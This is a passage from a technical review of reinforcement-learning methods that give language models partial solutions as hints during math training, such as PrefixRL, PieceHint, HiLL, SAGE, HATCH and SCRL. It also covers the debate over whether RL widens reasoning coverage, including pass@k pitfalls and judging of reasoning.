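POPE always trains on unhinted problems too, so its results can't show what training on hinted problems does alone. When Setlur and colleagues trained only on hinted problems, in the experiment described earlier, accuracy without hints still rose, an effect they call back-generalization. Amrith Setlur is a lead author of both papers, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

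POPE's theory doesn't predict this result. It shows that a model with the highest possible total reward on hinted and unhinted problems also has the highest possible reward on the unhinted ones, but that total already includes the unhinted problems. A model that stored separate answers for hinted and unhinted prompts could learn to solve the hinted problems without improving on the unhinted ones. The improvement must therefore come from the weights that both kinds of prompt share.

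The source of the hints also affected how well the learning carried over. Long hints from the Llama model's own solutions produced a measurable gain by 800 steps. Long hints from Qwen3-4B's solutions produced little gain even after 800 steps, though a mixture that included shorter ones still worked. The researchers suggest that long hints from another model put Llama in situations it would rarely reach alone, so practising there does little to improve how it starts a problem.

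The full method, PrefixRL, adds problems without hints to the training data. Like POPE, it never shortens its hints. On the hard training problems, PrefixRL was about twice as compute-efficient as supervised training followed by RL, even counting the compute used to find the solutions. Its final accuracy without hints was 45 points higher than the strongest baseline's with Llama and 30 points higher with Qwen.

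PrefixRL's hints cover 40% to 80% of a solution, whereas in POPE's earlier experiments hints covering a quarter were already too long to help. The type of solution could explain the difference. POPE takes its hints from concise written solutions, in which a quarter of the text may contain the main idea. PrefixRL takes them from the model's own long reasoning, in which a quarter may be mostly false starts and checking. *Reinforcement Learning With Hints*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, notes that POPE needs problems with known solutions, which can be expensive to obtain. PrefixRL needs only known answers, but it may have to sample very many attempts to find a correct one.

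Setlur and colleagues then examined whether the model was copying the approach in its hints. They trained it on hints from a single solution to one hard problem and counted how often particular theorems appeared in its answers. More than half of the hints included the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which determines whether a list of numbers can be the friend counts of a group of people. The theorem appeared in almost 90% of the model's hinted answers at the start of training. That share fell steadily, while the share that included a theorem by Dirichlet rose from under 2%. The model's unhinted answers changed in the same way, although it never trained on them.

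In a test on another problem, fewer than a tenth of the hints contained the word the researchers were tracking, yet its frequency in hinted and unhinted answers rose and fell together. The evidence comes from only two problems, and counting words is a crude measure, since a model can name a theorem without using it or use it without naming it. But if the model had simply been copying its hints, mentions of Erdős–Gallai should not have declined. The model occasionally used the Dirichlet approach before training, so training did not teach it a strategy it had never used.

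These results are evidence against a narrow version of the two-part explanation, in which hinted practice improves only how the model finishes a solution, because the model also began unhinted solutions differently. Overlapping internal states could explain this change. Setlur and colleagues offer a similar account, which they describe as speculation.

An experiment that put another problem's solution in the prompt provides further evidence against copying. The model practiced on a problem that asked how many games each of 30 teams in two unequal divisions must play for every team to play the same number. The prompt also contained a solved problem about giving each of 300 people the same number of friends. Training on the teams problem greatly improved the model's performance on the friends problem, but hardly raised the probability it assigned to the solution it had been shown. The trained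 model was more likely to produce a different solution that reached the same answer.

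## PieceHint, HiLL and Teach to Learn: which hints help once they are gone

AdaBack and most other methods so far adjust how much of a solution the model sees, always starting from the first line. Three methods from 2026 also choose what the hint contains. PieceHint shows the steps that look hardest and removes the easier ones first. HiLL trains a second model to write hints and penalizes hints the solver depends on too much. In *Teach to Learn*, which appeared in September, a single model writes the hints and solves the problems, and hinted attempts count for less as training goes on.

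### Keeping the hardest step longest

In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that a hint taken from the start of a solution often covers routine work and misses the step where the model gets stuck. In their method, PieceHint, a language model divides the reference solution into complete steps, called pieces. GPT-4 then scores each piece from 1 to 5 for how original it is, how hard it is to derive, and above all how much the later steps depend on it.

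One of their examples concerns 100 towns with roads between some of them. For any two towns that share a road, there is a third town with no road to at least one of them. The task is to find the largest possible number of roads. GPT-4 scored the solution like this:

| Piece | Score |
|---|---|
| Restate the condition in terms of graphs | 2 |
| Notice that not every pair of towns can have a road | 2 |
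| Guess that it is best to pair off the towns and leave out the road within each pair | 4 |
| Calculate 4,950 − 50 = 4,900 | 2 |
| Check that this plan meets the condition | 5 |
| State the answer | 1 |

PieceHint trains only on problems that the model solves in 10% to 40% of attempts. If the success rate is 15% or lower, the hint starts with the three highest-scoring pieces. Between 15% and 35% it starts with one piece, and above 35% the model gets no hint. After every second visit to a problem, the hint loses its lowest-scoring piece. A three-piece hint lasts for six visits, with only the highest-scoring piece left for the last two.

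This order lets the model practise the easier steps while it still has help with the one it can't find. A prefix hint can't do that, because shortening it always removes the latest steps first. But the hardest piece disappears all at once, after a set number of visits, whether or not the model has succeeded. If the model still can't find that step by the seventh visit, it is in the same position as under plain RL.

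GPT-4's scores may also miss the place where the model gets stuck. In the towns problem, GPT-4 gives its top score to checking the plan, but the reward depends only on the final number, which a model can get by guessing the right plan and never checking it. The calculation that gives the answer ties for third with two other pieces.

A second example does measure where a model gets stuck. A farmer keeps chickens, rabbits and geese. At night the chickens hide their heads and each goose stands on one foot, but the number of feet minus the number of heads is the same as during the day. There are 56 feet during the day, and the task is to find the number of heads at night. The key step is to show that there are as many geese as chickens.

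The model failed all 16 attempts without a hint and succeeded once in 16 with the first three steps. The key step alone raised its success rate to 28%, and PieceHint's three pieces raised it to 44%. The 44% is less impressive than it looks because the two extra pieces give the model the total number of chickens and rabbits, 14, and the number of heads at night, which is also 14.

### PieceHint against uniform hints

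The main ablations start from OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, the model that QuestA also used. Scores are average percentages on six mathematics benchmarks, without hints:

| Hints during training | Average |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.5 |
| First half of the solution | 56.5 |
| Random pieces | 58.7 |
| First quarter of the solution | 60.4 |
| Highest-scoring pieces, never removed | 60.8 |
| Highest-scoring pieces, removed gradually (PieceHint) | 62.6 |

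Choosing pieces by score beat choosing them at random by 3.9 points and beat the better prefix by 2.2. Part of the lead over random pieces may come from leaving out the final answer, which GPT-4 scores as trivial but a random choice can include. Fang and colleagues also ran a direct comparison with StepHint, an earlier method, using the first quarter of the solution as the hint. StepHint scored 58.8, although the same kind of hint had scored 60.4 in the ablation. This unexplained 1.6-point difference is almost as large as the 1.8 points gained by removing hints.

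The researchers did not try removing the pieces in a different order, so the 1.8 points are evidence for withdrawing hints and then practicing without them, but not for removing the least valuable pieces first.

Tests with deliberately bad hints suggest that the content of the hints mattered less than the training itself. On AIME 2024, the model scored 44.0% before training and 54.5% after training with normal hints. It reached 51.2% when the hints used the worst pieces and 50.6% when they contradicted one another, so training with contradictory hints produced 63% of the gain from normal hints. The choice of problems helps explain this, because a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in a group of 16 attempts without hints.

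The table doesn't include plain RL. On a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, plain RL raised the average from 53.4% to 58.8%, and PieceHint raised it to 62.9%. If both runs trained on the same problems, hints account for 4.1 points of PieceHint's 9.5-point gain on this model, or 43%.

A fixed score for each piece also can't reflect how that piece's value depends on which others remain in the hint. *KnowRL* uses general principles as hints instead of solution steps, and chooses them by measuring the model's accuracy with different combinations. Removing one principle from a hint sometimes raised accuracy, but in roughly 40% to 60% of cases, removing several such principles together led to lower accuracy than the average for removing them one at a time.

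### HiLL: how plausible is the attempt without the hint?

GPT-4 scores PieceHint's pieces once, before training. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead judge each hint by how the current model responds to it. In their method, HiLL, this model, the solver, first attempts a problem eight times without a hint. If all eight attempts fail, a second model, the hinter, reads the problem, one failed attempt and the reference solution, and writes four hints. The solver then makes eight attempts with each hint. HiLL trains the solver on the attempts that used the best hint, and trains the hinter on the scores of all four hints.

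The score depends partly on a number that Xia and colleagues call hint reliance. For an attempt τ at problem q with hint h, it is

$$\rho(\tau) = \log \pi(\tau \mid q, h) - \log \pi(\tau \mid q),$$

where π is the solver's probability of writing that exact text. If the attempt is as likely without the hint as with it, its reliance is zero. If the hint makes it ten times as likely, its reliance is 2.3. The reliance of a hint, $\rho_c$, is the average over the correct attempts made with it.

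Let p be the success rate without the hint and $p_h$ the success rate with it. Then

$$\rho_c = \log\frac{p_h}{p} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \ge p_h\, e^{-\rho_c}.$$

The first term measures how much the hint raises success. The second, which can't be negative, measures how much the hint changes the mix of correct solutions.

Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, a usual one and an unusual one. Two hints each raise the success rate from 1% to 50%. Hint A makes both solutions 50 times as likely, while Hint B mostly promotes the unusual one:

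| | No hint | Hint A | Hint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with the usual solution | 0.9% | 45% | 5% |
| Attempts with the unusual solution | 0.1% | 5% | 45% |
| Success rate | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Hint reliance | – | 3.91 | 5.67 |
| Lower bound on success without a hint | – | 1% | 0.17% |

Both hints get 3.91 from raising success fiftyfold. Hint B gets another 1.76 for changing which solution the model writes.

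Xia and colleagues call the inequality a transfer bound, but it describes the solver before the training update. In the example, the solver's success without a hint is 1% whichever hint it has just seen. The 0.17% for Hint B is a looser bound on that same 1%, so it doesn't mean the solver will learn less from Hint B.

The hinter's reward for a valid hint is

$$R = \big(1-\hat p_h^{\,8}-(1-\hat p_h)^8\big)\cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(\hat\rho_c,0)}{0.3}\right).$$

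The first factor estimates how likely a group of eight attempts is to include both successes and failures. The second is the weight that penalizes reliance, where $\hat\rho_c$ is reliance divided by the attempt's length in tokens. If the solutions in the example are 20 tokens long, the weight is 0.52 for Hint A and 0.39 for Hint B, so HiLL trains on Hint A. A hint that reveals the answer receives −0.2.

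When the researchers removed the weight, reliance climbed steadily during training. With the weight, it stayed low throughout. Average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, without hints, were:

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 37.8 |
| Plain RL | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| HiLL without the weight | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 44.2 |

The weight added 0.9 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen, between a third and a half of HiLL's lead over plain RL. On two tests outside mathematics, it added 0.8 and 1.8 points. These differences are small, and the researchers chose the best of several checkpoints using the same benchmarks they report. Each method trained for the same number of steps, but a HiLL step took 3.8 times as long as a plain RL step with Llama and 2.6 times as long with Qwen.

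The weight also changed the hints. One problem asks for the curve traced by the intersection of two moving lines. With the weight, the hinter wrote an 18-word hint to express the intersection using a parameter and then eliminate the parameter. Without the weight, it wrote 108 words that set up the coordinates and listed the equations to write. The solver succeeded in one of eight attempts with the short hint and three of eight with the long one. Low reliance therefore came with shorter hints and less help, and either could have contributed to the better scores. Training a hinter with a penalty on length alone would help separate these effects.

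### SAGE: hints the model writes for itself

*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAGE, in which the solver writes its own hints from the reference solution, at three levels of detail, instead of using a separate hinter. The solver first works without a hint. If every attempt in a group fails, it tries again with the vaguest hint, then with more detailed ones, until an attempt succeeds or it has used the most detailed hint.

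One problem asks for the number bases b in which 17 divides 97. The vaguest hint is to rewrite both numbers in terms of b. The most detailed hint is to write them as b + 7 and 9b + 7 and subtract a multiple of the first from the second so that b cancels. As the model improves, it can move from the detailed hint to the vague one.

SAGE beat plain RL by 2.0, 1.2 and 1.3 points on three models. Without the weight that penalizes reliance on hints in its reward, HiLL scored 0.2 points lower than SAGE on one of the two models they share and 0.4 higher on the other. Training a separate hinter therefore seems to have brought little benefit until the reward included that penalty.

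Liao and colleagues also tested who should write the hints, using 4,500 problems that the model had never solved during earlier training. After 200 steps, fresh hints, which the solver wrote during training, did 0.8 points better than GPT-5's at two levels of detail and 0.1 worse at the third. In a longer test at the middle level, the solver's fresh hints led to an average of 58.3%, compared with 56.5% for GPT-5's hints and 55.4% for hints the solver had written before training. Keeping hints up to date apparently matters more than having a stronger model write them.

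### Turning down the hinted attempts

*Teach to Learn* combines features of SAGE and HiLL. In its method, HATCH, the solver writes its own hints and trains on how well they work. After eight failures on a problem, it writes four hints and makes eight attempts with each, and all 32 can contribute to the update. A hint's reward depends on how much it raises the success rate and on the log-probability difference that HiLL uses.

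The paper identifies a risk in this, which it calls hinted reward shift. Hints keep turning failed groups into useful ones, so the shared update can come to favour solving with hints. During the first 50 steps, the gradients from hinted and unhinted attempts were often almost at right angles, so an update that helped with hinted problems did little for unhinted ones. Accuracy rose faster at first with several hints per problem than with one, but it later fell, while accuracy with one hint kept improving.

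HATCH therefore multiplies the advantages of hinted attempts by a weight β that it recalculates during training:

$$p_t = \frac{f_t}{f_t+m_t}, \qquad \beta_t = \min(\kappa\, p_t^{\gamma},\,1).$$

Here $f_t$ is a running average of the share of problems on which every unhinted attempt fails, and $m_t$ is the same average for problems with mixed results. The constant κ sets the strength of the weight, and γ sets how sharply it falls. The best value of γ was 5. With that value and κ = 1, the weight is 0.33 when $f_t$ is four times $m_t$, 0.03 when the two are equal, and 0.0003 when $m_t$ is four times $f_t$. The hints themselves need not get shorter or vaguer.

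On Qwen3-8B, the average scores on nine mathematics benchmarks were:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 38.02 |
| Constant weight on hinted attempts | 44.96 |
| Plain RL | 47.58 |
| Linear decay | 48.25 |
| HiLL | 49.44 |
| Staged exponential decay | 51.25 |
| Weight from training data (HATCH) | 53.76 |

With a constant weight, the hints left the model 2.6 points behind plain RL. HiLL never reduces the weight of its hinted attempts and still beat plain RL, but it trains on only one hint per failed problem. The harm may therefore come from combining many hinted attempts with a constant weight.

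Staged exponential decay closed 71% of the gap between the constant weight and HATCH. A preset decline can therefore produce most of the benefit, although responding to the training data added another 2.5 points. The paper does not compare different constant weights, so part of the benefit could come from giving hinted attempts less influence overall.

The main results are more reliable than most in this area. They average three runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points. The researchers chose checkpoints using separate problems, but compared values of γ on the test benchmarks. The weight is also the same for every problem in a batch, so when most problems become easier, hinted attempts lose influence even on problems the model has never solved.

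Updates that improve hint writing can make the model worse at solving problems. HATCH therefore removes the part of the hint-writing update that directly opposes the solving update. If the solving update is (1, 0) and the hint-writing update is (−0.5, 1), HATCH changes the second to (0, 1) before adding them. Without this correction, the score fell to 51.93%. When the model wrote fresh hints but was not trained on hint writing, it scored 50.16%. With fixed hints from a larger, 30-billion-parameter model, it scored 48.80%.

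### What low reliance can hide

A hint can have low reliance because it leads the model to something it was already likely to write. In the example with two hints, HiLL ranks Hint A higher, and with that hint the model's usual solution is still by far the most likely. Training on attempts made with Hint A could raise a 1% success rate considerably, which is valuable, but mainly by reinforcing a solution the model already had. HiLL penalizes Hint B for giving the model practice with a solution it almost never writes.

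Reliance also depends on wording. Xia and colleagues found that reliance rose when they introduced the hint with "Here is a hint to help you", because the solver then wrote phrases such as "Given the hint". Removing the introduction made the attempts more plausible without a hint, though the mathematical help was the same.

Dividing by length can also leave a hint that gives away the answer with almost no penalty for reliance. Suppose an attempt is 500 tokens long and matches what the model would have written alone, except that the hint makes the correct final number 500 times as likely. Its reliance per token is 0.012, and the weight is 0.96. HiLL therefore depends on its separate check for leaked answers to catch such hints.

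One hint that the paper presents as conceptual shows the risk. The problem asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The answer is exactly 25. The low-reliance hint mentions a triangle with sides of 14, 12 and 10, then adds that the result is "just above 25".

A better test would keep a hint fixed and measure reliance on it repeatedly during training. If the model learned the hint's strategy, it would become more likely to use that strategy correctly without the hint, and reliance on the hint would fall. HiLL's low reliance can't show this, because the hinter keeps writing new hints. The higher scores are evidence that low-reliance hints are good to train on, but they don't show whether the model learned a strategy from them.

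A model can also benefit from hints at test time without needing them. *KnowRL* tested four models on eight benchmarks, with and without its selected principles in the prompt:

| Model | Without hints | With hints | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, before RL | 60.5 | 63.6 | 3.2 |
| JustRL, trained without hints | 68.6 | 69.8 | 1.2 |
| QuestA, trained with hints | 67.8 | 71.6 | 3.8 |
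| KnowRL, trained with hints | 70.1 | 74.2 | 4.1 |

The two models trained with hints gained about four points from the principles, while the model trained without hints gained about one. The models' training also differed in other ways, so hints may not explain the whole difference. But KnowRL's model, which gained the most from hints, also had the highest score without them.

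## Do the gains show new strategies or easier credit assignment?

Easier credit assignment can itself lead a model to a new strategy. In the chain-of-parities task, AdaBack's hints left the model so little to write that it could learn from the reward which bits mattered, and it found a rule that plain RL never did. Evidence that hints make credit assignment easier, such as less noisy gradients, therefore doesn't show whether the model has learned a new strategy.

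It also isn't obvious what counts as new. A language model gives every possible text some probability, and Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concede that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given astronomically many attempts. Amani and colleagues ask whether training can lead a model to solutions that were exponentially unlikely before training, which makes novelty a matter of degree. In 2,048 attempts, random answers in the right format would solve a chain-of-parities input about 3% of the time, but an untrained model would solve the ten-step problem 86% of the time, so it would appear to have that ability already.

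### Four possible outcomes

Training with hints can improve a model in four ways, which may occur together:

| Outcome | Observation that would mark it |
|---|---|
| Faster learning | Plain RL on the same problems reaches the same scores if it runs long enough, including at large k |
| Wider coverage | Without hints, the model solves new problems by valid reasoning that the starting model and a fully trained plain RL model both miss in many attempts |
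| Memorised solutions | Scores without hints rise on the training problems but not on new ones |
| Better use of hints | Scores rise when the prompt contains a hint but not when it doesn't |

Testing a model on new problems without hints is enough to detect whether its gains come from memorised solutions or better use of hints. In their simulation, Phan and colleagues detected memorisation this way in the model that always saw full solutions. Distinguishing faster learning from wider coverage is harder because it requires a plain RL run that has stopped improving, many attempts per problem, and some way to tell a sound solution from a lucky answer. Researchers also disagree about whether plain RL ever widens coverage.

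### The case that RL only reweights

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after plain RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

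In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and held out another 821. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@256 as percentages:

| Training steps | Training problems | Held-out problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

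Most of the drop in pass@256 came after step 150. In the first 150 steps, pass@1 on held-out problems rose by 14.9 points and pass@256 fell by only 0.8. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. The experiment is therefore at least as strong evidence against training too long on a small set as it is for a general limit on RL.

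The lists of solved problems are more direct evidence. On AIME24, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RL model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20. Both solved the same 19, so the RL model solved one new problem and failed on four that the starting model had solved. The programming result is harder to dismiss because it is nearly impossible to write a program that passes a set of tests by guessing.

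Yue and colleagues also argue that the starting model could already have written the RL model's solutions. They measured the solutions' perplexity under the starting model, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the tokens on average. The RL model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the starting model's answers. But this test used only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide one unlikely step that the solution depends on. In a 1,000-token solution, lowering one token's probability from 1 to 1 in 10,000 raises the perplexity by less than 1% but makes the whole solution 10,000 times less likely.

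Their explanation is that plain RL learns only from text the model has sampled, and pretraining keeps those samples close to what the model already knows. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger one, did raise the whole pass@k curve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also limits the argument to RL without external exploration. A hint comes from outside the model and, even with suffix-only updates, starts it from a point it might never have reached, so the argument about plain RL doesn't automatically apply to hinted training.

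### Evidence that RL can widen coverage

The number of problems a model can solve can stay the same even as the set of solvable problems changes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that the starting model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable under ordinary RL, both on a validation set like the training data and on a separate benchmark, while other problems stopped being solvable. When training used only the hardest group of problems, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's.

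Part of such a gain could be sampling luck, as with QuestA's newly solved AIME problems. Sampling the untrained model a second time would show how many problems become "newly solvable" by chance.

*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that before RL, a vision-language model never solved mazes of at least five steps and two turns, even in 512 attempts. After RL, it solved about 10% of two-turn mazes, and the path length it could handle grew from two steps to about six. Because a maze's difficulty depends on its length and number of turns, training can start with mazes the model sometimes solves and move on to harder ones. Mathematics problems rarely come in a series graded this way.

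In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) added a teacher's solutions to reinforcement learning. They sampled each training problem up to 256 times and recorded how many attempts the model needed to solve it. They then chose ten problems that took more than 32 attempts and ten that the model never solved. The model was trained to imitate the teacher's solutions to these 20 problems, then trained with GRPO on a wider range of problems. They repeated the cycle three times.

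Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, training with shortening hints raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5. This gain fits Yue and colleagues' view that new strategies have to come from outside the model. However, the main comparison doesn't include a model trained only to imitate the teacher, so it can't show how much of the gain came from RL. Two of the three tests were also AIME exams, where lucky guesses can raise pass@256.

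*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the findings by dividing training into two stages that differ in how probability moves between solutions, so coverage can both shrink and grow. On this view, whether a researcher reports shrinkage or growth could depend on how long the model was trained.

### Why a large k can mislead

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a uniform random guess is right one time in a thousand. Repeated guessing does surprisingly well:

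| Guesses per problem | Chance that at least one is right | Problems solved out of 30, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3% | 1 |
| 256 | 23% | 7 |
| 1,024 | 64% | 19 |
| 2,048 | 87% | 26 |

Yue and colleagues' AIME24 curves go up to 1,024 attempts per problem. With that many attempts, guessing random numbers would solve as many problems as their RL model did, which was 19. In Xie and colleagues' pass@2048 tests, no model solved more than 65 of 90 problems, while random guessing would solve about 78.

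The models did worse than chance because they don't guess uniformly but tend to repeat the same wrong answers, and giving a wrong number 500 times is no better than giving it once. A model can therefore lose coverage just by becoming more consistent in its mistakes, even if it can reason through as many problems as before. RL usually makes answers less varied, so comparing coverage favours the untrained model.

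Guessing also gets easier when a problem narrows the options. If a model guesses in one attempt out of ten and chooses among 50 plausible answers, it guesses correctly in 0.2% of attempts, which is enough for a pass@2048 of 98%.

Yue and colleagues tested whether guessing could explain the AIME24 result. They had the untrained model answer the problems without any reasoning and removed those it occasionally got right, which left 18 of the 30. The pass@k curves still showed a similar pattern, so guessing weakens the AIME evidence but doesn't explain all of it.

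*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, Cover@τ, which counts a problem as solved only if at least a fraction τ of the attempts are correct. At τ = 1%, a lucky guess that succeeds once in a thousand attempts no longer counts. The drawback is that a valid new strategy that works equally rarely doesn't count either, although such rare successes separate the problems RL can learn from those it can't.

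### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

A more direct remedy is to read the solutions. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought), is otherwise the same as the usual pass@k estimator.

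They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and to the same model after DAPO training, with K up to 1,024. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning in each solution three times. When only the final answer had to be right, the original model caught up with the DAPO-trained model at large K, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be right, the DAPO-trained model stayed ahead at every K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The paper plots the gaps but doesn't state their size. The benefit was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, and there was none on Minerva.

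The untrained model can reach a correct answer through incorrect steps. In one problem, the corners of an octagon are coloured red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. The model counted 20, 40 and 46 suitable colourings with two, three and four blue corners. The correct counts are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the model's final answer was still correct. The model may have seen the answer in its training data, which would be another way to inflate pass@k. Such exposure can't explain the results on AIME 2025, where the gap was especially large, because that exam took place after the model's training data ended.

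The obvious weakness is that the judge can approve flawed solutions. If it did so 10% of the time and its three verdicts were independent, all three would be wrong only 0.1% of the time, but one model judging the same text three times will often repeat its mistake. Even a 2% rate of false approval matters at large K, since a model with 50 flawed solutions that reach the right answer would have a 64% chance of getting credit for at least one. These errors probably help the untrained model more, because it has more flawed solutions to approve, so they would tend to make the gap look smaller.

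Other judging errors could exaggerate the RL model's lead. The judge is instructed to count missing steps as mistakes, so it may reject a short but valid solution. If the RL model writes out its work more fully, that may explain part of its lead. Wen and colleagues checked some difficult cases by hand, but they tested only one pair of models in the main comparison and acknowledge that they need more models and subjects.

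In Yue and colleagues' manual checks, the model before RL found valid solutions to slightly more problems than the RL model did. On the hardest AIME24 problems left after their filter, the 7-billion-parameter model had at least one valid solution to five of six problems before RL and to four of six after it. On GSM8K problems that were solved similarly rarely, the figures were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. The AIME samples are too small to contradict Wen and colleagues' curves, which also come from a larger model.

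Even careful readers can miss an error. Yue and colleagues print one solution as an example of correct reasoning, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right. The method is sound, so it is debatable whether this solution should count as correct reasoning.

Wen and colleagues also offer a reason why rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning. If sound reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to reach the right answer, and a group of attempts contains both successes and failures, GRPO on average favours the sound attempts.

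Their formula shows how a hint that nearly gives away the answer can weaken this effect. Suppose half the attempts reason soundly, and that sound attempts earn the reward with probability α = 0.9 and flawed ones with probability β = 0.1. Sound attempts then get an average advantage of +0.8 and flawed ones −0.8. With the hint, α might rise to 0.95 and β to 0.9, which shrinks the advantages to about +0.1 and −0.1. The model earns many more rewards, but they hardly distinguish good reasoning from bad. This is one way a hint can help the model reach correct answers without teaching it the missing strategy.

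### SCRL: paying for each part of a problem

If easier credit assignment explains most of the benefit of hints, a method that improves credit assignment directly should do as well or better. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried such a method, Subproblem Curriculum Reinforcement Learning (SCRL), in *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*. The same Tsinghua University laboratory produced Yue and colleagues' paper.

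The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 turns each reference solution into four questions of increasing difficulty, the last of which is the original problem. A program can check the answer to each question. The model being trained sees all four questions and answers them in order in a single attempt. An answer earns a reward only if it and every earlier answer are correct. GRPO's formula then compares attempts on each question separately, and the result applies only to the tokens that answer that question.

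For example, suppose four attempts all fail the original problem but get different distances:

| Parts solved | Advantage, part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | +0.58 | +1 | +1.73 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | +0.58 | +1 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.58 | −1 | −0.58 | 0 |
| None | −1.73 | −1 | −0.58 | 0 |

Ordinary GRPO would give the model no training signal from this group, whereas SCRL gives it a signal on three of the four parts. The extra questions are not phased out during training, but in every group of eight, the other four attempts are at the original problem alone, so the model also practises without them.

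Jiang and colleagues trained on 1,024 hard problems for 300 steps. These are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base, with pass@64 averaged from the paper's results for each benchmark:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 60.0 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-V3.2 solutions | 28.0 | 63.6 |
| GRPO | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| DAPO | 31.0 | 60.9 |
| QuestA (300 steps) | 32.0 | 56.3 |
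| SCRL | 35.0 | 60.7 |

SCRL had the best single-attempt accuracy by three points. It also avoided GRPO's loss of coverage, but it solved barely more problems at pass@64 than the untrained model, and DAPO matched its pass@64 without using subproblems. The paper's headline gain of 4.6 points in pass@64 on three hard tests is over GRPO, and the gain over the untrained model on those tests is only 0.9 points. Imitating solutions gave the highest coverage but much lower accuracy.

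The lead over QuestA may partly reflect differences in training length. This version of QuestA trained for 150 steps at each hint length, while the original trained for 2,000 steps in total, and it allowed answers only about a third as long. SCRL's attempts were also about 50% longer than GRPO's on average, so the two methods didn't use the same compute for the same number of steps. The gains over GRPO were smaller with larger or different models, at 1.9 points for Qwen3-14B-Base and 0.7 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

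The ablations on five of the benchmarks give a surprising answer about credit assignment:

| Training | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|
| GRPO on the original problems | 40.3 |
| GRPO on four times as many hard problems | 41.2 |
| GRPO on the subproblems as separate questions | 41.7 |
| All parts shown together, reward for the final answer only | 43.9 |
| Separate reward for each part, even after an earlier mistake | 41.9 |
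| SCRL | 44.2 |

Showing the subproblems but rewarding only the final answer produced 3.6 of SCRL's 3.9-point gain. Separate rewards for the subproblems, the point of the method, added only 0.3. Jiang and colleagues conclude that effective training needs both separate rewards and the rule about earlier mistakes. The results support the rule, since separate rewards without it did worse than rewarding only the final answer. But a 0.3-point gain is little reason to prefer SCRL's credit assignment to ordinary GRPO on the same prompts.

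The subproblems seem to work mainly as hints. In one example, a ball bounces inside a triangle, and the task is to count the launch directions that bring it to a corner after exactly 2,009 bounces. The first subproblem is to find the number of bounces on the way to a given point, with a hint to unfold the triangle into a grid. The second includes the condition 2(a + b) − 3 = 2,009, whose left side is the answer to the first. The model can see both subproblems, so it can earn the first reward by copying the formula.

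SCRL therefore doesn't isolate credit assignment as cleanly as its design suggests. It shows that a well-structured prompt can raise accuracy without reducing coverage, and that most of this benefit remains when every token in an attempt gets the same reward.

### The cases compared

The table shows which methods have the comparisons needed to tell the outcomes apart. "Matched" means plain RL ran on the same model and problems. The last column refers to each method's main results.

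| Method | Hint schedule | Imitates hint tokens? | Practice without hints? | Matched plain RL run? | Coverage compared with starting model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3 | All lengths throughout | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| UFT | Falls to zero on a fixed curve | Yes | Yes, and only that at the end | Yes | No |
| AdaBack | Adapts to each problem | No | 10% of draws | Yes | No, only with plain RL |
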